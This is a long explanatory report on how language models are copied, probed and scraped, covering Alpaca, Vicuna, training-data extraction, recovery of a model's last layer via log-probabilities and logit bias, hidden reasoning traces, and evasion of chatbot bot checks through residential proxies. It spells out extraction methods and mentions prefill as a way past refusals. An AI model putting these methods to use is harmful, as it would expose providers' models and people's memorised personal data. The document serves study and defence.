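A limit on requests would have made little difference. The researchers asked for up to 20 tasks per request. At 20 per request, 52,000 tasks take 2,600 requests, plus some for the discarded ones, and a single account with the 60-a-minute limit above could send 2,600 requests in 42 minutes. Even if every task had needed its own request, one account would have finished in about 14 hours, and 1,000 accounts could have done it in seconds from their full buckets. A token limit would have been harder to avoid, because packing more tasks into a request does not reduce the amount of text.

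Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers with its teacher's on everyday tasks, such as writing emails and social media posts, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. A near-tie on such tasks is weak evidence of how the models compare on difficult ones. The developers also reported that Alpaca often made up facts. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma.

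The extraction ban did not apply to the researchers because they had paid for access through the API. The training ban was more of a concern, and they cited it as one reason for prohibiting commercial use of Alpaca. They closed the public demonstration after about a week, citing its running costs and weak content filters, but left the 52,000 examples online. OpenAI's rate limits no longer protected those answers, since anyone could train on them without querying OpenAI.

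### Vicuna takes its examples from ShareGPT

ShareGPT was a browser extension and website, independent of OpenAI, that let people publish their ChatGPT conversations with one click. A team from the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities downloaded about 70,000 of these conversations and used them to train Vicuna, which they announced on 30 March 2023.

Before training, the team converted the web pages to plain text, removed unsuitable or low-quality conversations, and split long ones to fit the model's context window. Training the 13-billion-parameter version, which also started from LLaMA, cost about $300.

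The Vicuna team scraped ChatGPT's answers and collected its distillation data in a single download from ShareGPT. It gathered the answers in bulk by machine, without OpenAI's permission, and trained Vicuna on them. ShareGPT offered a public interface for such downloads, so the team did not have to break into anything. OpenAI could not have used its technical controls to stop the collection, because the conversations had taken place weeks or months earlier. They came from thousands of different people asking genuine questions, who would have been well within their rate limits.

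Using ShareGPT saved the team little in API fees. If the conversations averaged 2,000 tokens, 70,000 of them would contain 140 million tokens, which would have cost $280 at the March 2023 price. The actual cost would have been somewhat higher because the API charges for the earlier part of a conversation again at every turn. But the team could not easily have bought 70,000 conversations in which people asked what they actually wanted to know and followed up when the answer was unsatisfactory. ShareGPT provided these users' questions along with the answers.

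The team used GPT-4 to grade Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, scoring each answer out of 10. Vicuna received 92 percent of ChatGPT's total, and GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45 percent of the questions. The team called the test non-scientific and found that GPT-4 was a poor judge of answers to programming and mathematics questions. Still, Vicuna appeared to be nearly as good as ChatGPT, and it cost only a few hundred dollars to train.

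### Style without knowledge

Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues challenged that impression in May 2023 with *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained three public models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, to imitate ChatGPT, and varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from ShareGPT, and the rest from a public set of ChatGPT answers and chat groups where people posted conversations with the bot.

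The copies looked impressive at first, when crowd workers rated about 70 percent of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers then ran tests with known right answers, including general knowledge, programming and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. Training on more data of the same broad kind improved the scores little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them. Starting from a larger model helped much more.

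They also tried a narrower approach, using ChatGPT to generate about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly. ChatGPT itself scored 31%.

| Starting model | Before copying | After broad ChatGPT data | After targeted ChatGPT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

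Targeted data closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. Broad data widened the gap for both. The researchers concluded that the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and that crowd workers without the time or expertise to check the facts had rewarded the style. Closing the whole gap by imitation would take either an enormous amount of data covering every kind of task or a better starting model, and they thought developers of open models would do better to work on the latter.

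Many researchers in 2023 therefore regarded cheap copying as less of a threat than Alpaca and Vicuna had suggested. But the experiments covered only starting models that were weak by later standards and ordinary chat answers without long reasoning traces. Later work found that training on copied outputs can transfer much more capability. Jiang now cites Alpaca and Vicuna as showing that small models can gain substantial capabilities from a proprietary model's answers. The targeted results had already suggested this, since a competitor who wants one valuable skill does not need to copy everything else.

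The experiments also complicate one justification for the training ban. Anthropic warns in its help article that models trained on Claude's outputs will not have Claude's safety measures. Gudibande and colleagues found that copies trained on ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic text than the models they started from, so some of ChatGPT's safety behavior had carried over. This does not refute the warning, because toxicity is only one kind of harm and a copy does not come with the provider's filters and monitoring.

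### Ten thousand passages for $200

In November 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, described how to extract passages that ChatGPT had memorised from its training text. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as a conversational assistant, which normally kept such passages out of its answers. The researchers found prompts that made it abandon this behaviour and produce unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from the training data.

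OpenAI does not publish its training data, so to identify copied passages the researchers gathered about nine terabytes of web text and searched it for stretches of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched ChatGPT's output. A match of that length is very unlikely to be a coincidence. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages for about $200 in API fees. In a sample of the outputs, 16.9 percent contained memorised personal information. The researchers estimated that someone willing to spend more could recover about a gigabyte of training text.

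The passages cost less than half as much to extract as Stanford paid for Alpaca's examples, but they would be of little use for building a rival to ChatGPT. They were fragments of web pages that a developer could have downloaded directly, and they contained almost nothing of what OpenAI had added by training the model to answer questions. The risk was to the people named in them, and a rate limit could do little to stop a single answer from revealing a telephone number.

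The researchers told OpenAI about the problem at the end of August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They warned that filtering out their prompts would leave the memorised passages in the model, so different prompts might still extract them.

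## Services stop returning probabilities and reasoning, 2024 and 2025

Some of the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's memorised passages were also trying to recover the parameters of OpenAI's models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) copied the entire last layer of two of these models for less than $20. Nobody had previously recovered precise information about the parameters of a commercial language model through its API. The attack used the log-probabilities that OpenAI's API returned with its answers.

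### How logits reveal the last layer

The last step in a language model is a multiplication. After processing a prompt, the model holds the result as a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. It multiplies g by a fixed matrix W, which has h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, and so gets one logit per token:

logits = W · g

Many companies keep the width h secret because it is a clue to the size of the whole model. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

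Suppose a model has only four tokens and a width of 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits of the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

A copier who sees only the last column can still notice that C equals B minus A. Any further prompt would also give a combination of A and B. The rank of a set of lists is the largest number that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank stays at 2 however many prompts the copier sends, so the width must be 2. Rounding errors blur this pattern in real models, so the researchers looked for the point where new lists added almost nothing. On an open model with a known width of 2,048, they got 2,047.

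The same lists reveal most of W. If the copier writes A and B side by side as columns, the four tokens have the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This matrix is W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix G, whose columns are the hidden vectors of A and B. The copier therefore has W "up to a linear transformation". This preserves the relations between tokens, so the third row is the sum of the first two in both matrices. The copier still lacks the h × h entries of G. For the smallest LLaMA model, that would be about 17 million numbers, compared with 131 million in the layer itself. More queries can't reveal them, because a different last layer would produce exactly the same logits if the earlier layers differed to match.

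### From five log-probabilities to a whole layer

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number added to the logits of chosen tokens to make the model favour or avoid them. The researchers could recover all the logits by combining these two features.

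Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 5, and the copier wants to find the logit of an unlikely token, which is 0. A bias of 10 raises the unlikely token's logit to 10, which puts it in the top five. The service converts logits into log-probabilities by subtracting the same amount from each, so the two values it returns still differ by 5. The copier then subtracts the bias and learns that the unlikely token's true logit is 5 below that of the most likely token. One query can expose four tokens this way, because the most likely token must be the fifth, as a reference. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the full list for one prompt, and the copier needs slightly more than h such lists. Finding the width alone takes fewer queries because it requires only slightly more than h tokens from each list.

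| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had agreed to the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers did not carry out the full recovery on the last three models.

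The dollar costs are low because each query is only a few tokens long, but recovering ada's layer took up to 20 million queries. An account limited to 60 requests a minute, the rate used earlier, would need up to 231 days to send that many, while 1,000 such accounts would need less than six hours.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same weakness. The researchers collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, for under $1,000. The rank stopped rising at about 4,600. They guessed the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs could only push the estimate up. Models of that width typically have around 7 billion parameters, although the total could be much higher if gpt-3.5-turbo used only some of its parameters for each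 token.

Neither group could run a copy of an OpenAI model afterwards. The method cannot recover the earlier layers because they contain non-linear steps, and a single such step is enough to make it fail. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the last layer on its own.

### The APIs change

The researchers had noticed the weakness in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it applied to commercial APIs, according to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They warned the affected companies in December and published in March 2024. Google, and then OpenAI on 3 March, restricted API queries that combined a logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

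The attack was still possible under the restrictions, but it took more queries. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias required shows how far its logit was below the highest one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as before. Removing logit bias altogether would have stopped every attack either group knew of, but customers use it to block unwanted words and control the format of answers.

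Providers have since withdrawn more of these features. Microsoft lists log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported in its documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models on the Azure cloud service. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the absence of log-probabilities was a bug. The reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. It gave no reason, though Libon and colleagues attribute such restrictions at many providers to the risk of extraction.

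In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log-probabilities from a single call to work out which number format a model computes in. They found that OpenAI had moved from 32-bit numbers in GPT-4 to a 16-bit format in GPT-4o. The number format is far less information than a layer of parameters, but rate limits can't prevent an attack that needs only one call.

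Withholding log-probabilities also removes training material for a student model. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that students typically do better when trained on a teacher's logits than on its text alone. But a student can still learn a lot from text, especially when it includes the teacher's reasoning.

### OpenAI hides o1's reasoning

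OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to write a long reasoning trace before each answer. o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students.

ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of the trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains the decision to hide the trace itself mainly as a way to keep it useful for monitoring. OpenAI wanted to be able to read the trace for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. The trace is useful for this only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train it to follow content policies or please users. OpenAI also did not want to show users the unfiltered text that might result. Its other considerations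 included user experience and competitive advantage.

Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals training on its models' reasoning. Safety and commercial arguments both support hiding that reasoning, so the policy does not show which mattered more. OpenAI has since released gpt-oss, which anyone can download, and developers can read its raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the models on its own servers will not offer this "for the time being". The company apparently accepts some exposure of raw reasoning, although it could hardly hide the reasoning of a model running on someone else's computer.

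Libon and colleagues report that Anthropic also summarises the traces of its Claude 4 models. They point out that summaries can reduce delays as well as limit extraction.

OpenAI still withholds raw reasoning traces from API customers, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. Customers can request summaries, but for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. Those who do not want OpenAI to store their conversations can receive the trace in encrypted form and send it back with the next request. The model can then continue from its earlier reasoning, which the customer cannot read.

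### What students learn from traces

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose traces anyone could read. DeepSeek, which OpenAI has accused of copying its models, also used R1 to train smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems and 200,000 covered writing and other tasks, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek trained the six models only to reproduce the examples, without reinforcement learning.

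The second column in the table below gives scores on the 2024 AIME, and the third gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. All scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 73.3 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 |
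| Same size, reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples | 47.0 | 55.0 |

The last two rows show how much work a copier can avoid. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but it scored far below the student that had imitated R1. DeepSeek concluded that small models need enormous computing power to learn reasoning by themselves, and even then may not match students that imitate a stronger model.

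In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed only 1,000 examples to train an open model with 32 billion parameters. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer each one through an API that returned its reasoning trace. They dropped badly formatted examples and questions that either of two open models could already answer, then chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, preferring those with long traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

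The open model solved 26.7 percent of the AIME problems before this training and 50.0 percent afterwards. Its score rose to 56.7 percent when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. Its teacher scored 60.0 percent. The exam has only 30 problems, so the two models were one problem apart, which is too small a gap to rank them reliably. On GPQA Diamond, the open model improved from 49.0 to 59.6 percent.

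Careful selection mattered more than volume. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the selected set, while training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results. The training worked even though an automatic grader accepted only 53.6 percent of the teacher's answers in the final set. The researchers kept the wrong answers because they wanted the student to learn how to reason.

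A rate limit can do little to prevent the collection of datasets this small. At 60 requests a minute, one account could collect 1,000 traces in about 17 minutes and all 59,000 in about 16 hours.

The results look very different from those of 2023, when Gudibande and colleagues found that copies of ChatGPT had picked up its style but little of its knowledge. In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues still described in their blog post a common view, which they had shared, that distilling a model was generally no cheaper than training one. The results changed partly because the starting models had improved, as Gudibande and colleagues had said they would need to. The student models of 2025 were also trained on a narrower set of skills, using complete solutions instead of short chat answers.

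The warning about knowledge still partly holds. DeepSeek's smallest student model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME, which requires little more than school mathematics. It scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which also tests scientific knowledge. Reasoning traces seem to teach a small model how to work through problems much more readily than they teach it facts.

These students all trained on full traces, so their scores do not measure how much protection a summary gives. Copiers have also tried to make models repeat their hidden reasoning in the visible answer. A copier may not need a particular company's hidden traces. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for s1.1, a later version of their student. Hiding traces therefore mainly protects the skills in which a closed model is ahead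 of the best open ones.

### Removing prefill

Anthropic used to let callers prefill the start of a reply. Libon and colleagues report that it removed the feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still supports it. Honest developers had good uses for prefill, such as starting a reply with a data format's opening bracket to get the answer in that format.

A copier could use prefill to control what kind of text the teacher produced. A reply that already begins "First, I will work through every case" is more likely to continue with detailed working that a student can learn from. The copier could also start the reply with a student's half-finished solution for the teacher to complete, giving the student an example suited to its mistakes. Without prefill, the copier has to ask for these things in the prompt, and the teacher may respond differently.

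Removing prefill therefore narrows the interface for copiers, but this does not show that Anthropic removed it for that purpose. Prefill can also help users get past a model's refusals by making the reply begin as though the model had already agreed. That would be reason enough to remove it, and there may have been others.

### What honest customers lose

Log-probabilities let a developer see how confident a model is. A company sorting complaints can ask a model whether each one is urgent, compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and send complaints where the two are close to a person. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer described using a large bias to limit the returned log-probabilities to a chosen set of tokens. After 3 March 2024, the bias still affected what the model wrote but no longer changed the log-probabilities, so this method stopped working.

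Finlayson and colleagues cared more about letting outsiders check on providers. The set of logits a model can produce depends on its last layer, so it works as a signature. If the signature changes, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. If the logits change but the signature stays the same, the provider may have altered only a hidden instruction or part of the model. Customers could use this to detect unannounced updates, or to catch a company selling someone else's open model as its own. The researchers thought these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, since knowing a model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model, and they saw no need for providers to change their APIs.

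Hidden reasoning costs customers more directly, because they pay for text they can't read. In an example in OpenAI's guide, the customer pays for 1,186 output tokens but sees only 162, because the other 1,024 are reasoning. Willison, who builds software on language models, called hiding the reasoning a big step backwards because he could no longer examine how a model had arrived at its answer to a complex prompt. Researchers outside the company also can't check whether a summary matches the hidden reasoning.

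OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them in part by training o1 to include any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This helps customers who want a good explanation, but not those who want to know what the model considered and rejected. It also means that some of the useful reasoning still reaches anyone trying to copy the model.

These changes barely affect a brand tracker, because the website it scrapes has never shown log-probabilities or offered prefill. If shoppers see a summary of the reasoning, the tracker can collect that too. The changes reduced what a copier could learn from each answer, but not how many answers a scraper could collect.

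## Scraping of chat websites and the browser checks against it, 2024 to 2026

Many people now ask chatbots what to buy, and companies pay to find out which products the chatbots recommend. The New York firm Profound, founded in August 2024, says it tracks these recommendations for more than 700 large brands and agencies and captures answers as they appear in a consumer's browser. Investors valued it at $1 billion in February 2026 and $1.8 billion in September, according to Everything-PR's *Profound Reaches $1 Billion Valuation with $96M Series C*.

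Promptwatch, which sells a similar service, says its software opens a chatbot in a browser, enters the customer's question, and copies the answer and its citations. It repeats this every day for each model and language. Other firms track advertising. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by May Adthena was monitoring them across more than 300,000 prompts a day, PPC Land reports.

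### Why trackers don't just use the API

Trackers say the API would give them the wrong answers, and independent research largely supports them. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 shopping questions typed by real users and submitted each one three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites without logging in. Immediately after each answer, they sent the same question to the company's API. They measured the overlap in citations by dividing the number of sites cited by both the website and the API by the number cited by either. For example, if each cites three sites and they share one, the overlap is one in five, or 20 percent.

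| Average overlap between cited sites | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Website, same question asked again | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, same question asked again | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Website compared with API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

Chatbots rarely cite the same sources twice, so some of the mismatch is chance. But the sources from the website and the API overlapped only about half as much as those from two visits to the website. Different models may explain some of that gap, since the researchers could not confirm that ChatGPT's website and API ran the same one. The website more often cited technology publishers such as TechRadar, while the API more often cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus. A manufacturer that relied on the API might therefore overestimate how often shoppers see its pages.

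Companies that sell tracking report larger differences between ChatGPT's website and its API. Kaleta (2026), in *Why You Cannot Track AI Visibility Through an API*, written for the tracking firm Surfer, reports an average of 12.1 cited sources per answer on the website and 3.1 through the API. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found just over three cited pages on both. The two studies may have counted different parts of the page. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, found that the website lists extra sources in a side panel labelled "More", which the API does not return. Surfer also asked each question only once per method, so it could not separate the effect of the method from chance.

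Trackers also send the same questions repeatedly because answers vary, and a single request would miss many of the sites that shoppers see. In the test by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's website cited an average of 2.65 different sites per question after one request and 5.56 after three.

### What scraping companies sell

A tracker can automate browsers itself or buy the answers from a scraping company. Bright Data's *Best ChatGPT Scrapers of 2026* compares five scrapers and ranks Bright Data's own first. The company says its product returns ChatGPT's text, links, citations, maps and shopping results, and records whether ChatGPT searched the web. It also advertises automatic CAPTCHA handling, more than 150 million network addresses and a 99.95 percent success rate, but publishes no test results to support that rate.

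Bright Data's pay-as-you-go price is $1.50 per 1,000 answers. At that rate, the brand tracker in the earlier example would pay $450 a month for its 300,000 answers. Bright Data also suggests using the answers as synthetic data for "training pipelines", so it is openly seeking customers who want to train models as well as marketers.

Conductor's *Scraping vs. API* calls scraping "risky and unreliable", though Conductor sells a competing service. Providers could reduce demand for scraping by publishing figures themselves. In June 2026, Google added reports on its AI answers to Search Console, its free tool for website owners, according to AdExchanger (2026). But Search Console covers only the owner's own sites on Google, and brands also want data on their competitors and on ChatGPT.

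Academics who study chatbots use some of the same methods. Both research teams automated browsers and sent their requests through changing network addresses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that terms against browser automation may make it harder for outside researchers to repeat such tests. Researchers may get another route in the European Union, where the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Services in that legal category have duties to give researchers access to data.

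### Midjourney and Stability AI

Some scrapers want training data rather than market research. Midjourney, which sells access to an image generator, had an outage of about 24 hours on 2 March 2024. Four days later, it blamed "botnet-like activity from paid accounts" and linked the accounts to employees of a rival, Stability AI. It banned all of Stability's staff, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Midjourney Bans All Stability AI Employees Over Alleged Data Scraping*. The accusation, according to Cartoon Brew's *AI-rony*, was that a bot had been collecting users' text prompts together with the images Midjourney made from them.

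Developers train image generators on such pairs of text and images. Midjourney's users had also worked out which prompts produced good pictures, much as ShareGPT's users had supplied useful questions.

Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, denied that the company had ordered any scraping. According to Slashdot, he wrote that his team had not been scraping and used "synthetic & other data" instead. He found it confusing that two accounts could have caused the outage, and said that if an employee was responsible, it was unintentional. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, replied that he had sent Mostaque information to help with an internal investigation. These statements do not establish whether Stability collected the images or trained a model on them.

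Midjourney also announced that it would ban all employees of any company responsible for "aggressive automation" or for taking down the service. The accounts in this case belonged to paying customers, so requiring a subscription would not have stopped them. The outage drew attention to them, and a slower bot might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Shared conversations in search engines

In the summer of 2025, people discovered that they could find other users' chatbot conversations through Google. The share button in ChatGPT, Grok and Claude creates a public page for a conversation. Search engines had listed many of these pages, which made them easy for scrapers to find.

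ChatGPT's users had to tick a box to let search engines find a shared conversation, but many seem to have misunderstood the option. *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025) reported that a researcher had scraped almost 100,000 shared conversations, more than the 70,000 the Vicuna team had used to train its model. The scraped conversations included discussions of confidential contracts and relationship problems. OpenAI removed the option and worked with search engines to delete the results, but it could not recall copies others had already made.

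Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave users no such choice. Search engines had listed more than 370,000 of its conversations by August, including medical and psychological questions, according to Nolan (2025), *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*.

Google listed just under 600 shared Claude conversations, even though Anthropic had used robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away from them. Martin (2025), in *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that users had posted the links online, but one user told Martin that they had not posted theirs. Shared conversations appeared in Google's results again in July 2026, and some reportedly contained the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*,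 reported that the results soon disappeared from Google but that many of the links still worked.

Limits on prompts can't stop this kind of scraping, just as they couldn't have stopped the Vicuna team's download. The provider can limit how many shared pages each visitor opens, tell search engines not to list those pages, or require a login, though a login would make sharing less convenient.

### How a chat website looks for bots

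A chat website that doesn't require an account has to screen visitors by their connection, browser and behaviour. In March 2026, an independent analyst decrypted 377 of the programs that ChatGPT's website used to check visitors' browsers. The programs examined 55 properties of the browser, the network connection and the ChatGPT page. The analysis also described a small computation and checks on typing and pointer movements.

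Each request comes from a network address, and public records show which company operates the address and roughly where it is. An address in a data centre suggests a server, while one from a home internet provider suggests a person. ChatGPT's checks used the visitor's address, city and region as recorded by the security company Cloudflare.

A **browser fingerprint** is a combination of details that a web page can read about a visitor's graphics hardware, screen and fonts. One detail reveals little, but the combination may be rare enough to recognise the same browser on a later visit. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties would give about a million combinations (2²⁰), but real properties are related to one another, so they distinguish fewer browsers. The service can look for combinations that don't make sense, such as a supposed phone with a desktop screen, or for one unusual fingerprint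 shared by thousands of apparently separate visitors.

ChatGPT's page is a program built with React, a common toolkit for websites. As it runs, it stores internal data about the page and the session, and the checks looked for some of this data. A script that sends prompts straight to the server, as the unofficial clients of 2022 did, never runs the page, so it would not normally have this data.

**Typing and pointer behaviour.** People pause between keystrokes and move the pointer unevenly, while a simple script may fill in a whole prompt at once. But people also paste prompts, dictate them or use assistive software, so unusual typing by itself is weak evidence of automation.

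ChatGPT's website also gives the browser a puzzle, a form of the proof of work described earlier. Browsers solved 72 percent of these puzzles in under 5 milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds each, 10,000 puzzles would take 50 seconds, whereas Dziedzic and colleagues' puzzles made one copier wait almost six hours for the same number of queries. ChatGPT's puzzle therefore delays a scraper very little, and probably serves mainly to confirm that the visitor's browser runs the page's code.

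Even an accurate combination of these checks would flag many real people. Suppose 1 visitor in 100 is a bot, and the checks catch 99 percent of bots and wrongly flag 1 percent of people. Out of a million visitors, they would flag 9,900 bots and 9,900 people, so it makes more sense to give flagged visitors a further check than to block them all.

### The case for the checks, and the objections

Nick, a member of OpenAI's integrity team, defended the checks in an online discussion of the analysis. He said that they protect ChatGPT from bots, scraping and fraud, and that OpenAI wants to keep free and logged-out access available by reserving scarce graphics processors for real users. He said the effect is negligible for most people and that a very small percentage experience a slight delay.

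OpenAI also applies the checks to people who have logged in, because a logged-in account can still be automated or misused. This annoyed a subscriber whose team spends more than $2,000 a month on ChatGPT. He often had trouble using the site through a VPN, which hides the user's network address. Another participant argued that customers who stay within their paid limits should be free to automate their use.

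Others objected on privacy grounds, since the details that help identify a bot can also help a website track a person. One said that users were starting to need two browsers, one that permits such checks and another that resists tracking. But a Firefox user reported that ChatGPT worked well with the browser's anti-fingerprinting setting and a VPN on, and considered fingerprinting less bad than the login and phone verification that ChatGPT required in its early days. Several participants accused OpenAI of hypocrisy for treating scrapers as attackers after scraping other people's writing to train its models.

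### Residential proxies and NetNut

Websites often treat home internet connections as more trustworthy than data centres, so scraping companies rent access to home connections. A residential proxy relays a customer's traffic through a phone, television or other device in someone's home, so the traffic reaches the website from that home's IP address. Some owners agree to this, for example in return for a small payment, but others don't know it is happening.

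On 2 July 2026, Google and the FBI acted against NetNut, one of the largest of these networks, owned by the Israeli company Alarum Technologies. The FBI seized hundreds of domains, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control devices, and its Android security software began disabling apps that contained NetNut's code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices. In one week in June, 316 groups of attackers, including criminals and spies, used addresses that Google suspected belonged to NetNut. Alarum said it took the matter seriously and would cooperate with investigators.

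With 2 million IP addresses, someone sending 10,000 prompts a day could use each address only once every 200 days, so a limit on requests per address would never take effect. Blocking the addresses would also harm the residents who use them, and Google warns that their service providers may already block their legitimate traffic.

NetNut also sold a ChatGPT scraper, which Bright Data listed at $99 a month for 77,000 requests. *How SEO Services Became Infrastructure for Model Distillation*, an essay from July 2026, found that NetNut's catalogue also included scrapers for Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. No public evidence links NetNut to model copying, and Google's announcement does not mention it. The essay argues that scraping and copying rely on similar services, but acknowledges that nothing published connects NetNut with the cases Anthropic has described.

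The seizure may not reduce the supply of proxies for long. After Google disrupted another large network, IPIDEA, in January 2026, many of IPIDEA's customers moved to NetNut. IPIDEA bought capacity from competitors and resold it. New devices are also easy to find. The tracking firm Spur found that 42 percent of the apps available for LG's smart televisions contain code that turns the television into a proxy, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

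### Why browser checks seldom stop model copying

Most of the checks have nothing to measure when a copier pays for API access:

| Check | On the chat website | On the API |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | A data centre is suspicious | A data centre is normal, because customers run software there |
| Browser fingerprint | Available | No browser |
| The page's application | Available | No page |
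| Typing and pointer | Available | No typing or pointer |
| Small computation | A few milliseconds per puzzle | Possible, but would burden every customer's software |

A copier with an API key also faces the checks much less often than a scraper does. A scraper that opens a new browser session for every question, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did, would face them 300,000 times to collect 300,000 answers. The copier might face them once, when opening the account on the company's website.

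Browser checks matter more when a copier needs many accounts, either to get around limits or to replace accounts the provider has closed. Each sign-up may involve another check, and the provider can easily link accounts that share an IP address. Copiers can use residential proxies to hide these links, and other tools to manage logins and replace blocked accounts. Scrapers who need to see ChatGPT as a logged-in user can use the same proxies and tools. Action against a proxy network can therefore hinder both copiers and scrapers, even if the network's operators have never knowingly served a copier.

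Someone copying a model could also buy answers scraped from its website, as Bright Data's mention of training suggests. The browser checks would then protect the model directly by making the training data more expensive. But the copier would get a poorer product than API customers do, because the website's operator chooses which model a logged-out visitor gets, and ChatGPT's logged-out page does not name it.

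## Identity checks, regional bans and networks of false accounts, 2024 to September 2026

API requests carry a key but don't come from a browser, so a provider that wants to keep copiers off its API has to know who holds each account. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers services in mainland China, and from 2024 both enforced this restriction more strictly.

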